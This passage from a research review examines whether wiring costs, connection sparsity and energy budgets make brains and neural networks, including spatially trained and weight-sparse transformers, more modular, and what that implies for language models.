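At equal communicability, a connection that spans four grid steps is penalized four times as much as an equally strong one between neighbors. At equal length and strength, a connection is penalized more if its two units already communicate easily. The penalty for the control networks, γ Σ|W<sub>ij</sub>|, depends on a connection's strength but not its length, so they had a connection cost but no wiring cost.

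Achterberg and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each kind, raising γ gradually across each set. The task showed a goal in one corner of a small grid, hid it during a delay, and then required the network to choose whichever of two options was closer to the goal. In the follow-up, which used the same task, trained networks could exceed 90% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The spatial networks became more modular than the controls. Rearrangement alone cannot explain this, because it leaves Q unchanged. But as with the brain data, a preference for short connections can raise Q by itself, and this penalty directly favors short connections.

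Units with similar functions sat near each other, but Achterberg and colleagues also found mixed selectivity, in which a single unit responds to a combination of things, such as the goal and the available choices. Removing one cluster would therefore probably damage several kinds of information at once. The distance penalty made the network's structure more modular but did not produce the sharp functional specialization that Ngo hoped to use for pruning.

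Sheeran and colleagues repeated the comparison in spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as real neurons do, and trained them to recognize spoken digits in English and German. The spatial networks again ended up more modular, so the effect does not depend on one task or one kind of unit. But Q also rose during training in the controls, which had no distances. Modular controls spread their weights fairly evenly, while modular spatial networks concentrated them in a small share of the possible connections. Besides raising Q, distance seems to have narrowed the range of modular designs that training reached.

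The strength of the penalty also matters, as Wentworth's objection about balancing costs and benefits would predict. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity kept rising as the penalty got stronger, provided the penalty included distance. When it didn't, modularity peaked under a weak penalty and then fell. Penalizing distance may therefore need less careful tuning than penalizing weights alone, at least within the range tested.

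Modularity did not closely track performance in networks built from real anatomy. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) used the measured positions, connections and activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex to build 11 kinds of recurrent network. The most modular kinds reached a Q of 0.4 to 0.5, while the least constrained stayed near 0.1. One of the highly modular kinds performed poorly on two of the three tasks. One of the two best kinds overall scored 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1% on the three tasks without developing strong modules. The largest gains came from setting the initial weights according to how real neurons' activity was related, and shuffling which neuron received which weights made no significant difference. Since these networks did not need to be modular to do well, it is hard to argue that good performance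 alone would have made them modular.

### Swapping neurons to shorten the wiring

Brain-inspired modular training penalizes distance and also lets neurons change places. Liu and colleagues applied it to a recurrent network with 400 neurons on a flat 20 × 20 grid. The network learned 20 simple tasks modeled on experiments with rodents and monkeys, many of which share subtasks. The training objective was

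L = L<sub>pred</sub> + λ(Σ|w| + A Σ<sub>ij</sub> |W<sub>ij</sub>| D<sub>ij</sub>)

Here L<sub>pred</sub> is the prediction error, and the first sum covers every weight and constant in the network. The second sum adds a penalty for distance among the 400 neurons. λ and A set the strengths of the two penalties. Setting A to zero leaves only an ordinary penalty on weights, and setting λ to zero removes both.

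The swaps help when a network has found a good solution that relies on long connections. To replace those connections with short ones, gradient descent would have to weaken connections that the network needs, which raises the prediction error. Swapping two neurons' positions avoids this problem because it changes the lengths of their connections but not the network's predictions.

Liu and colleagues grouped neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. They then counted isolated neurons, those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbors, and measured how far each group spread across the grid. As a baseline, they shuffled the positions of each network's important neurons 10,000 times. Networks trained with the full method had far fewer isolated neurons and much more compact groups than their shuffled versions. Networks trained with an ordinary penalty, or none,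 looked no different from their shuffled versions.

The full method also left only about 100 important neurons. Most strong connections were short, but there was a second set of longer ones that probably linked different groups. On the 20 tasks, the network balanced accuracy and sparsity better than one with an ordinary weight penalty. On a harder set of 84 tasks, the two were about equal.

Liu and colleagues describe functional and anatomical clusters as emerging together, but they note that networks trained without the distance penalty can also form functional clusters. Both of their spatial measures compare a network with shuffled versions of itself, which shows that the method put similar neurons together but not that it made the functional groups more distinct. Swapping is designed to move neurons without changing what they do. Liu and colleagues leave stronger functional modularity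 to future work.

### Networks with the geometry of a human brain

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (August 2026) tested whether brain geometry makes a network's activity more like a brain's. Beyh, Kim and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 100 units, each representing one region of the human left hemisphere. A network had to remember a target through several delays and respond only when the same stimulus appeared again.

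They trained 100 networks of each of three kinds. Unconstrained networks could receive inputs and produce outputs through any unit. Masked networks received inputs only through units representing visual cortex and produced outputs only through units representing association cortex, which combines information from several sources. Spatial networks had the same masks plus a penalty based on the real distances between brain regions.

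| | Unconstrained | Masked | Masked and spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 92% | 74% | 76% |
| Training epochs until performance stabilized | 4,019 | 21,150 | 11,729 |
| Prediction of human brain activity, in standard deviations above chance | about 0 | about 0 | 5.5 |

The unconstrained networks learned fastest and scored highest. Accuracy fell when Beyh and colleagues used masks to restrict the inputs and outputs. Adding the distance penalty to the masked networks left accuracy about the same and cut training time by nearly half, so the penalty did not cause the unconstrained networks' advantage. Because no network had the penalty without the masks, the experiment cannot show the penalty's effect by itself.

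To compare the networks with brains, Beyh and colleagues used the five main patterns of activity in each network to predict brain scans of 100 people doing a different memory task. Only the spatial networks did better than five randomly chosen patterns. Part of the advantage came from neighboring units having similar activity. When Beyh and colleagues scrambled the layout but kept this smoothness, 200 retrained networks still averaged 3.4 standard deviations above chance. The real layout did better than any scrambled layout.

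During training, the spatial networks' connections first came to match the brain's geometry closely, then moved partly away from it as accuracy improved. This fits Bassett and colleagues' finding that the human brain uses about twice the minimum amount of wire. Solving the task seems to require some connections that minimizing wire length alone would remove.

The study is good evidence that geometry shapes how activity is laid out across the brain. It also shows that a network can learn a memory task without developing a brain-like organization, which counts against expecting task demands alone to reproduce the brain's particular layout. It is weaker evidence about whether the unconstrained networks were modular in some other way, because a network can have separable parts without resembling a brain.

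### Giving transformers a map

A transformer's units have no positions, so researchers who want to add a distance cost have to invent a map. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, built a small language model with 12 layers and arranged the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP component on a 28 × 28 grid. They assigned the positions at random, separately for each component, and trained the model to predict text while minimizing a spatial loss:

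SL = ½(1 − corr(r, d))

For every pair of nearby units, r is the correlation between their activity across the input text, and d is one divided by the distance between them. The spatial loss is 0 if r increases in exact proportion to d, so that closer pairs are always more correlated, and 0.5 if correlation has no relation to distance. Training multiplies the spatial loss for every component by 2.5 and adds it to the usual prediction loss.

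Rathi and colleagues use TopoLM's spatial loss as a stand-in for wiring length, reasoning that units with similar activity would need less wire if they were close together. The loss favors similar activity in neighboring units but does not measure connections, and TopoLM keeps all the connections of an ordinary transformer. Training therefore does not directly push the network to divide into groups with few connections between them.

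In TopoLM, units that preferred verbs or nouns formed patches. Rathi and colleagues measured this clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 when similar values are scattered at random and near 1 when neighbors match. TopoLM scored 0.48, against 0.11 for the same model trained without the spatial loss. Human brain scans scored 0.96, but a scanner blurs the activity of many neighboring neurons. Applying a similar blur raised TopoLM to 0.81 and the ordinary model to 0.60, so some of the clustering in brain scans may come from the scanner.

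*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024) restricted the transformer's connections instead of adding a loss. Attention normally compares a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from another, entry by entry. A Topoformer compares each key entry with the sum of a neighborhood of query entries, and the layer that processes the result has only local connections. Units developed smooth maps of preferences, for instance for sentences about living or nonliving things. But the two kinds of sentence produced very similar average activity, which suggests a shared population of units with slightly different preferences more than separate parts.

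More recent work starts from an already trained model. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) took Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model from Alibaba that handles text, images and sound, and placed units from all its layers on a single sheet. They then fine-tuned it on 4,364 videos with a spatial loss like TopoLM's. The resulting model, TOPO-OMNI, developed patches selective for faces, scenes, written words, speech and several kinds of reasoning.

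| Model and test | Without spatial constraint | With spatial constraint |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM, loss on new text (lower is better) | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| TopoLM, grammar test (BLiMP) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM, language understanding after fine-tuning (GLUE) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Topoformer, language understanding (GLUE) | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| TOPO-OMNI, questions about images and sound (OmniBench) | 43.7% | 43.8% |

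Rathi and colleagues describe TopoLM's drop in performance as close to nothing, which is fair for the GLUE and brain-prediction tests. The increase in prediction loss is harder to dismiss. TopoLM's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 21.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 19.4 for the ordinary model. A company training a large model would usually have to spend considerably more on compute to make up a difference of that size. The Topoformer figures also leave out the performance lost by using one attention head per layer, which the method requires. An ordinary model with several heads scored 78.1.

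TOPO-OMNI shows no measurable loss of performance, but its fine-tuning used the original model's own answers as targets, which would help preserve its abilities. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) also report little loss of performance in vision models and small language models. They found that the spatial constraint lowered the dimensionality of the models' activity, so the units varied in fewer independent ways. Making neighboring units similar could have this effect by itself.

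### Did the penalty separate functions or only move them?

A spatial loss almost guarantees clusters on the map. *Beyond topography* (2025) makes this point about vision networks trained to match similarity to distance across a whole layer. Training succeeds only if nearby units behave alike, so the loss requires localized patches and their presence is not a finding about the network. Patches that match human ones are more informative, because the loss does not specify their content.

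TOPO-OMNI's design makes it especially easy to move functions without separating them. After each layer, a matrix converts the model's activity into values on the sheet, and the inverse of that matrix converts them back. If nothing changes the values on the sheet, the two steps cancel out. Training can therefore adjust the coordinates to put similar values side by side while the model computes almost exactly what it did before.

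The comparison with a control model fits this explanation. AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data without the spatial loss. This control matched the response profiles of human brain regions about as well as TOPO-OMNI did, and predicted brain activity equally well in 11 of 12 regions. The selectivity was already in the model, and the spatial loss gave it a compact location.

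AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether the patches matter for behavior. When they suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of TOPO-OMNI that processes images, its ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, but it still recognized most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the patches for those other categories barely affected face identification. This is evidence of functional specialization, but it has two limitations. Their method subtracted the activity pattern that distinguishes faces from other things instead of silencing the units, so other information in those units could survive. And when they compared the effects of suppressing different patches, they measured only face identification. A double dissociation would also require showing, for example, that suppressing the body patch impairs body recognition.

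AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers can run similar ablations in models without a map by selecting units according to their responses. A map makes the targets easier to find. To show that it also makes functions more separable, an experimenter would have to run the same ablations on the control model and find more damage to untargeted functions there.

Ordinary language models may already have much of the separation that spatial training appears to create, but in directions of activity rather than in individual units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in these models. Dividing up whole units scored 0.33 and 0.16 on its two measures of selectivity, and rotating the activity first raised those scores to 0.85 and 0.67. A spatial loss applies to individual units, so it favors aligning such subspaces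 with units. That would make existing modules closer to unit-level ones without creating a new division of labor. The alignment could still help an engineer who wants to remove a set of units.

*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) directly tested whether spatial training changes more than the positions of units on the map. It selected the 16 units most closely tied to each of 20 classes and measured their causal influence on the output. Their influence score rose from 1.68 in ordinary networks to 2.79 with strong spatial training, but the units were only 6% closer together on the map, so rearrangement is unlikely to explain the increase. Individual neurons were no more likely to respond to a single concept. The increase in influence also needs to be tested in more networks. The study reports a very small p-value by treating 60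 combinations of class and network as separate cases, but they come from only three training runs per condition, and comparing those runs gives p = 0.08.

A simple baseline would help settle the question for the other models. Researchers could take a transformer trained without a spatial loss and search for the arrangement of its units that makes neighbors most alike. Rearranging the units doesn't change the network, so only clustering beyond what the best arrangement achieves would be evidence that spatial training altered the units themselves.

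### Limiting connections without any map

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), limited the number of connections without considering distance. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually tightened this limit. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This is more a fixed limit than a penalty, but it has a similar effect to Clune and colleagues' penalty on the number of connections, because a network can keep one connection only by giving up another. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes neurons with a few dozen connections each, compared with thousands in an ordinary model.

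Gao and colleagues then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model fixed at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. When they deleted a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on its task collapsed.

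The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

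Circuit size does not depend on the units' positions, so rearranging them cannot explain these results. Among these transformer studies, they are the clearest evidence that limiting connections concentrates a function in fewer units. They are not yet evidence of a double dissociation, because small circuits for different tasks could share neurons. Testing for one would require deleting each circuit and measuring performance on all the other tasks. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues also found concepts spread over several neurons that served other functions too, though less so than in dense models.

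*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role by themselves, which is not true of dense models.

Sparse models may separate functions that are more tangled in dense models. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so it should fail when a list is very long. The full sparse model did fail on very long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. In another test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a learned translation between their activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. These are early results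 on simple behaviors, but they suggest that limiting connections changes how a transformer arranges a computation more than which computation it learns.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed model size, sparser weights make the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both, but they had not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

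Strictly limiting a network's connections is inefficient partly because of hardware. Current chips multiply dense matrices very efficiently and gain little from scattered zeros, whereas a brain saves material and energy with every connection it does without. Developers training frontier models are therefore under nearly the opposite pressure. Spatial losses are practical to use, but most of their documented effect is on where functions are located. A strict limit on connections separates functions more, but developers have strong reasons to avoid it.

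This makes the number of connections a more likely cause of specialized parts in brains than their length. Each neuron in a large brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and a similar restriction makes a transformer's functions more compact even without a map. If sparse wiring does the same in brains, their specialized regions are weaker evidence about dense transformers, which have no such limit.

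## Energy budgets and the separation of neural codes

A brain uses resources for signaling as well as wiring. Pressure to save wiring mainly affects which neurons connect and where they sit, but pressure to save energy on firing could affect what each neuron represents. It could produce unit-level modules directly, by favoring neurons that respond to one thing over neurons that respond to several.

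### What a spike costs

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated how many spikes the human cortex's energy supply can support. He scaled up a detailed analysis of energy use in rat neurons to human neurons, which are larger and have more synapses. By this estimate, a single spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel. About half of that energy is used at the synapses where other neurons receive the signal, and another third is used to carry the spike along the axon.

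The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy in adults and closer to 50% in children. The cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, but most of that goes to upkeep, such as holding neurons at their resting voltage. Lennie calculated that about 13% is left for spikes, enough for neurons to average 0.16 spikes per second, or roughly one every six seconds.

Highly active neurons fire much faster than this. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, the energy budget allows only 1 neuron in 312 to send one at any given time, even if all the others are silent. An average rate of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

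Several of the quantities in this calculation are uncertain. When Lennie set them to fairly extreme values that all reduce the energy needed per spike, the average rate that the energy budget could support rose to 0.94 spikes per second, enough for about 1 neuron in 53 to signal strongly. His estimate that fewer than 1% of neurons can be highly active could therefore be several times too low, but the share would still be small. Recordings also suggest that few neurons are highly active. Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* describes measurements from inside cells, in which most cortical neurons fired far less often than the 10 to 100 spikes per second that researchers had commonly reported. Only the most active 3% to 20% of cells fired at those rates.

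The budget also seems hard to increase. Doing a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5% above its resting level, according to *The restless brain*. Energy use per neuron is roughly constant across species, even when neurons are larger, which suggests that neurons may operate close to their limit, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. Lennie concluded that regions of the cortex must share a fixed supply. If 3% of the neurons in the active regions were signaling strongly, only about a tenth of the cortex could be active at once. He thinks this helps explain why the brain controls blood flow locally and why it needs attention to select among tasks.

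Direct measurements of how much energy a particular task uses are much newer. Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, tracked glucose inside the neurons of behaving mice and found that a task used significantly less fuel once the mice had learned it. We would expect this if learning favors circuits that use less energy, but the result doesn't show that these circuits are more specialized.

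### Sparse firing is not modularity

When spikes use a lot of energy, a sparse code, in which only a few neurons are active at a time, is efficient because it carries more information per active neuron. Suppose a group of 100 neurons represents things by which of its members are active. With 3 active, there are 161,700 possible patterns, which can carry about 17 bits of information, or 5.8 bits per active neuron. With 50 active, the group can carry about 96 bits, but only 1.9 per active neuron, about a third as much. Lennie used an earlier analysis of this trade-off to estimate that the most efficient share of active neurons is about 3%.

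A sparse code does not have to be modular. If each of 1,000 inputs activates 3 neurons picked at random from the 100, each neuron responds to about 30 inputs, which may have nothing in common. Destroying any 10 neurons would disrupt responses to an arbitrary collection of inputs. Firing in this network is as sparse as Lennie's figure for efficiency requires, but no part of the network has a distinct function.

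Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, tested whether a pressure toward sparse firing separates functions. They trained small networks on data generated from six independent variables and penalized the neurons' total activity, a standard way to encourage sparseness. The neurons did not each learn to represent a single variable. In a second experiment, the data came from six categories, only one of which could be present at a time, and the same penalty gave the categories separate neurons. Sparseness may therefore help to separate things that never occur together, but it does not seem to separate things that vary at the same time, such as an object's color and position.

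### Why mixed neurons need a higher baseline

Whittington and colleagues proposed a different link between energy and specialization, based on neurons being unable to fire at negative rates. Suppose two neurons represent an object's horizontal and vertical position, each measured from −1 to 1. To represent −1, a neuron needs a baseline firing rate it can drop below. If each neuron represents one coordinate and has a baseline of 1, both rates stay between 0 and 2.

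The neurons could also carry the same information in mixed form. The first could respond to 0.8 times the horizontal position minus 0.6 times the vertical, and the second to 0.6 times the horizontal plus 0.8 times the vertical. This mixed code is a rotation of the separate code and would use the same energy if firing rates could be negative. But they can't, and each mixed neuron's signal can fall to −1.4, so each needs a baseline of 1.4.

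Whittington and colleagues measured energy as the average squared firing rate. Squaring the baselines and adding them gives 3.92 for the mixed pair and 2 for the separate pair. The rest of the energy comes from the variation around the baselines, which is equal in the two codes. For any number of neurons and variables, they proved that the lowest energy a code can have is

E = (1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k≠l</sub> |M<sub>jk</sub>| |M<sub>jl</sub>|

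Here M<sub>jk</sub> is neuron j's weight on variable k, a is the largest value a variable can take, and σ² is each variable's variance. C is the total variance of the neurons' firing, which is held fixed so that the network cannot save energy by representing nothing. The first term is the same for every code. The second adds to the energy whenever a neuron responds to more than one variable, and is zero otherwise.

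This result concerns functional specialization in single neurons. It doesn't specify where the neurons for each variable should be or how densely they should connect to one another.

### When mixing is cheaper

The proof assumes that the variables are independent, which is rarely true of the real world. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out what happens without this assumption. They studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it:

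z = W<sub>in</sub>s + b<sub>in</sub>, s = W<sub>out</sub>z + b<sub>out</sub>, z ≥ 0

The vector s holds the variables and z holds the firing rates, which cannot be negative. Among all the networks that reconstruct the variables perfectly, the best one minimizes

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W<sub>in</sub>‖² + ‖W<sub>out</sub>‖²)

where the first term is the average squared firing and the second is the cost of the weights, with λ setting its strength.

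To see when mixing pays, take one neuron that responds to the sum of two variables, and compare it with two neurons that each respond to one. (The mixed neuron could not convey both variables alone, so it has to be part of a larger population.) Suppose for simplicity that the variables average zero and are uncorrelated. The variation in firing then costs the same either way, so only the baselines, or biases, matter. Mixing uses less energy when

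b² < b₁² + b₂²

where b is the bias of the mixed neuron and b₁ and b₂ are the biases of the separate ones.

Suppose both variables range from −1 to 1 and have weights of 1. Each separate neuron needs a bias of 1, so the pair uses 1² + 1² = 2 units of energy. If both variables can reach −1 at the same time, their sum can fall to −2. The mixed neuron then needs a bias of 2, which uses 4 units, so separate neurons are more efficient. But if the two are never very low together, so that their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2. It then uses 1.44 units, less than the separate pair. Only the combinations of values that occur have changed, while each variable's range and the constraint on the network are the same.

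Two waves, one with twice the frequency of the other, give an example. Both swing between −1 and 1, and they are uncorrelated over a full cycle. But when the faster wave is at −1 the slower one is at 0, and their sum never falls below −1.125. The mixed neuron uses about 1.27 units of energy, against 2 for the separate pair. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, both waves eventually come arbitrarily close to −1 at the same time, and separate neurons use less energy. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce pairs of waves, and the networks mixed the frequencies when one was a multiple of the other and separated them when the ratio was irrational.

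Correlation adds another term. For two variables with weights w₁ and w₂, the condition for mixing becomes

b² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ < b₁² + b₂²

where ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is their covariance. In the example with a minimum sum of −1.2, a covariance of 0.3 would raise the cost of the mixed neuron to 2.04, and separate neurons would narrowly win. A negative covariance would make mixing cheaper still. The best code is fully separate only if no choice of mixing weights satisfies the inequality. The strength of the weight cost, λ, makes no difference to this.

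The most important feature of the data is therefore whether the variables can take their extreme values in every combination. A plot of two variables against each other should reach all four corners of a square. Correlated variables can still pass this test. Dorrell and colleagues also built a dataset in which removing one corner point switched the best code from separate to mixed.

### Evidence from networks and rodents

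Dorrell and colleagues tested whether these ideas hold in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. They used ReLU neurons, which cannot have negative activity, and penalized both activity and weights. When region and position varied independently, different hidden neurons encoded them. Without the constraints, this separation did not appear. Removing corners from the data caused far more mixing than removing points along the diagonal, and correlations that preserved the corners also caused less mixing.

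Without the constraints, the network learned the task but did not divide, even though the task had two clearly separable parts. This bears directly on the argument from brains to AI because it is evidence against the hypothesis that task demands alone make learning systems modular, though the evidence comes from a very small network.

The theory may also explain why two experiments on grid cells had different results. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at locations forming a hexagonal pattern. In one experiment, the pattern became distorted toward places where rodents found rewards. In the other, it rotated but still represented only space. Dorrell and colleagues point out that the first experiment kept the possible reward sites fixed for a day, which meant that many combinations of location and reward never occurred. The second alternated fixed rewards with randomly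 placed ones, so every combination was possible. They trained recurrent networks on simulated rooms and found that separate neurons encoded location and reward as long as some rooms had random rewards. Neurons mixed location and reward only when the rewards were fixed in every room.

Whittington and colleagues had earlier simulated animals that had to keep track of both their location and nearby objects. With ReLU neurons, whose activity can't be negative, the model developed two types of cell, one resembling grid cells and the other firing at particular distances and directions from objects. Without that limit, it developed only one type.

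These explain existing findings well. A harder test would be to control which combinations an animal experiences and predict in advance which neurons will mix them. Dorrell and colleagues agree that the theory needs more experimental validation.

### Problems with the theory

The energy argument for separating variables depends on how the penalty grows with firing rate. Dorrell and colleagues square the rate, so doubling a neuron's rate quadruples its penalty. In Lennie's calculation each spike uses the same amount of energy, so doubling the rate only doubles the energy used for firing. With a penalty of that kind, the mixed neuron in the first example has a penalty of 2, the same as the two separate neurons combined. Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge that in this case they can guarantee only that separating the variables takes no more energy than mixing them. Whittington and Dorrell (2026),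 in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, say that the penalty brains actually use is unknown, though it is probably related to the number of spikes and the strength of connections.

Another difficulty is that the condition assumes perfect reconstruction, so it gives full weight to every combination that ever occurs, however rare. When Dorrell and colleagues made one corner of a square occur only 1% of the time and allowed some error, the network ignored that corner and mixed the variables. A brain or an AI model that tolerates mistakes on unusual inputs could do the same.

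The most serious problem concerns nonlinear codes. Whittington and colleagues' second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the independent variables. They corrected it after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, and it now holds only if each neuron's firing is a linear function of the variables. They also give a four-neuron counterexample to the theorem without that restriction. One neuron fires when a mixture of two variables is positive, and another fires when the same mixture is negative. The other two divide up a second mixture in the same way. No neuron has to represent a negative number, so none needs a baseline. If the variables are spread evenly from −1 to 1, this code has an energy of 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code.

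If each variable had its own pair of neurons, the energy would also be 2/3, so in this example minimizing energy doesn't favor separate codes over mixed ones. The evidence for nonlinear networks therefore comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues found that simulated ReLU networks with five hidden layers separated the variables, but only in the later layers when the inputs were nonlinear functions of the variables.

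### Comparing the theory with a transformer

Whittington and colleagues trained their networks on a loss with four terms:

L = L<sub>nonneg</sub> + L<sub>activity</sub> + L<sub>weight</sub> + L<sub>prediction</sub>

The loss adds penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights to the error on the task. Removing any one of the three penalties from a simple linear network caused its neurons to mix the variables.

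A language model's standard training loss contains the prediction error. Weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights in many training recipes, is close to the third term. Nothing corresponds to the second term, so if a neuron's activity doubles and the predictions stay the same, the loss doesn't change. In the theory, mixed neurons are penalized because they need a high baseline, but a high baseline doesn't by itself increase a language model's loss.

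Weight decay cannot easily make up for this. Dorrell and colleagues showed that, for a given signal strength, the weight penalty is lowest when different variables use perpendicular directions in the network's activity. Giving each variable its own neurons achieves this, but so does any rotation of that code. In their simple setting, penalizing weights therefore favors subspace modules, whether or not they line up with neurons.

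Most current models don't keep their neurons' activity above zero either. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated MLP in modern language models, and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. It computes

(xW<sub>up</sub> ⊙ SiLU(xW<sub>gate</sub>)) W<sub>down</sub>

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU whose output can dip slightly below zero, to about −0.28. But the other factor, xW<sub>up</sub>, has no lower limit. If a neuron's gate input is 2 and its other factor is −3, its activity is about −5.3. A SwiGLU neuron can thus represent negative values without any baseline.

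The theory also assumes that there are more neurons than variables. If a language model's features overlap in superposition, the model has too few neurons to give each feature its own, regardless of how much energy that would use.

It is harder to say whether text would meet the condition on the data. A text's language and its topic can combine almost freely, so that pair of features might meet it. Many other pairs would not. For example, a grammatical feature of one language may never occur in another.

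Chips that multiply dense matrices normally do the same arithmetic for an inactive neuron as for an active one, so the hardware adds no penalty for activity. Mixture-of-experts models are an important exception because they use only a few of their sub-networks for each token. Skipping inactive neurons can also reduce the resources needed to run a trained model. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that, with well-optimized code, the savings grow roughly in proportion to the share of neurons skipped. But the training loss does not include these savings, so gradient descent does not optimize for them.

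### How sparse are language models?

Some language models are very sparse despite having no energy budget. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity in two models that use squared ReLU, which squares positive inputs and turns negative ones into exact zeros. One was a small GPT-style model the researchers trained, and the other was Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B, which combines attention with another kind of layer that moves information between tokens. *Stochastic activations* (2025) compared ReLU and SiLU in otherwise similar models with 1.5 billion parameters.

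| Model | Activation function | Exact zeros in the MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-style model, start of training | Squared ReLU | about 50% |
| Small GPT-style model, later in training | Squared ReLU | 82% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU | 92.7% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | ReLU | 94.8% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | SiLU | almost none |

The small model's training had no term that rewarded zero activations. About half of its neurons were inactive at the start, as expected if random weights make half of the inputs negative, and prediction training alone raised the inactive share to 82%. Sparse activity therefore arises without an explicit reward, at least with activation functions that can produce exact zeros.

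Models that use SiLU or similar functions have many values near zero instead. Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many of the smallest values they could set to zero before a model lost more than 1% of its performance. In tests on Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, larger models generally tolerated more zeros, though the number varied considerably between tasks. This shows that many small values contribute little, but the researchers introduced the zeros; they did not arise from training.

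About 7% of Nemotron's MLP neurons are active for a typical token, which is more than 20 times Lennie's estimate for the cortex. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Lennie counted only neurons that fire strongly, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted any value above zero. The high sparsity figures also describe only one part of each model. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) points out that even when parts of the MLP are more than 90% sparse, a much smaller share of the whole model's parameters is inactive.

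Some of the zeros come from neurons that contribute almost nothing for any input. In the 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model, a large fraction of the neurons had incoming weights less than a thousandth of the average size. These neurons make the model look sparser without specializing in anything. The experiments by Whittington and colleagues suggest that even where the active neurons change from token to token, sparseness alone would not give independent variables separate neurons.

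A typical large language model thus meets only one of the theory's three biological constraints, the penalty on weights, and only if its developers use weight decay. Models with ReLU or squared ReLU also meet the requirement that activity not be negative. Neither kind normally has the penalty on activity that makes separate neurons more efficient, and neither is likely to have enough neurons to give each feature its own. If neurons in the brain specialize because it saves energy, their specialization is therefore weak evidence that neurons in a language model will specialize too. The theory does less to weaken the evidence from whole brain regions, because it explains what single neurons respond to, not why large groups of them do related jobs.

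## Compute and communication costs in mixture-of-experts models

A standard language model's training loss doesn't include the energy the model uses, but its developer still has to pay for electricity and chips. The largest models don't fit on a single chip, so developers spread them over many machines. Data must travel between the machines, which takes time and power, as sending signals along axons does in the brain. If these constraints shape AI models the way wiring and energy constraints may shape brains, modular brains would be evidence for modular AI whether or not task demands alone are enough to produce modules.

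Developers reduce computation by using only part of a model for each token. The V3 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token (DeepSeek, 2024). DeepSeek (2026) reports that its later V4-Pro model uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or about 3%.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

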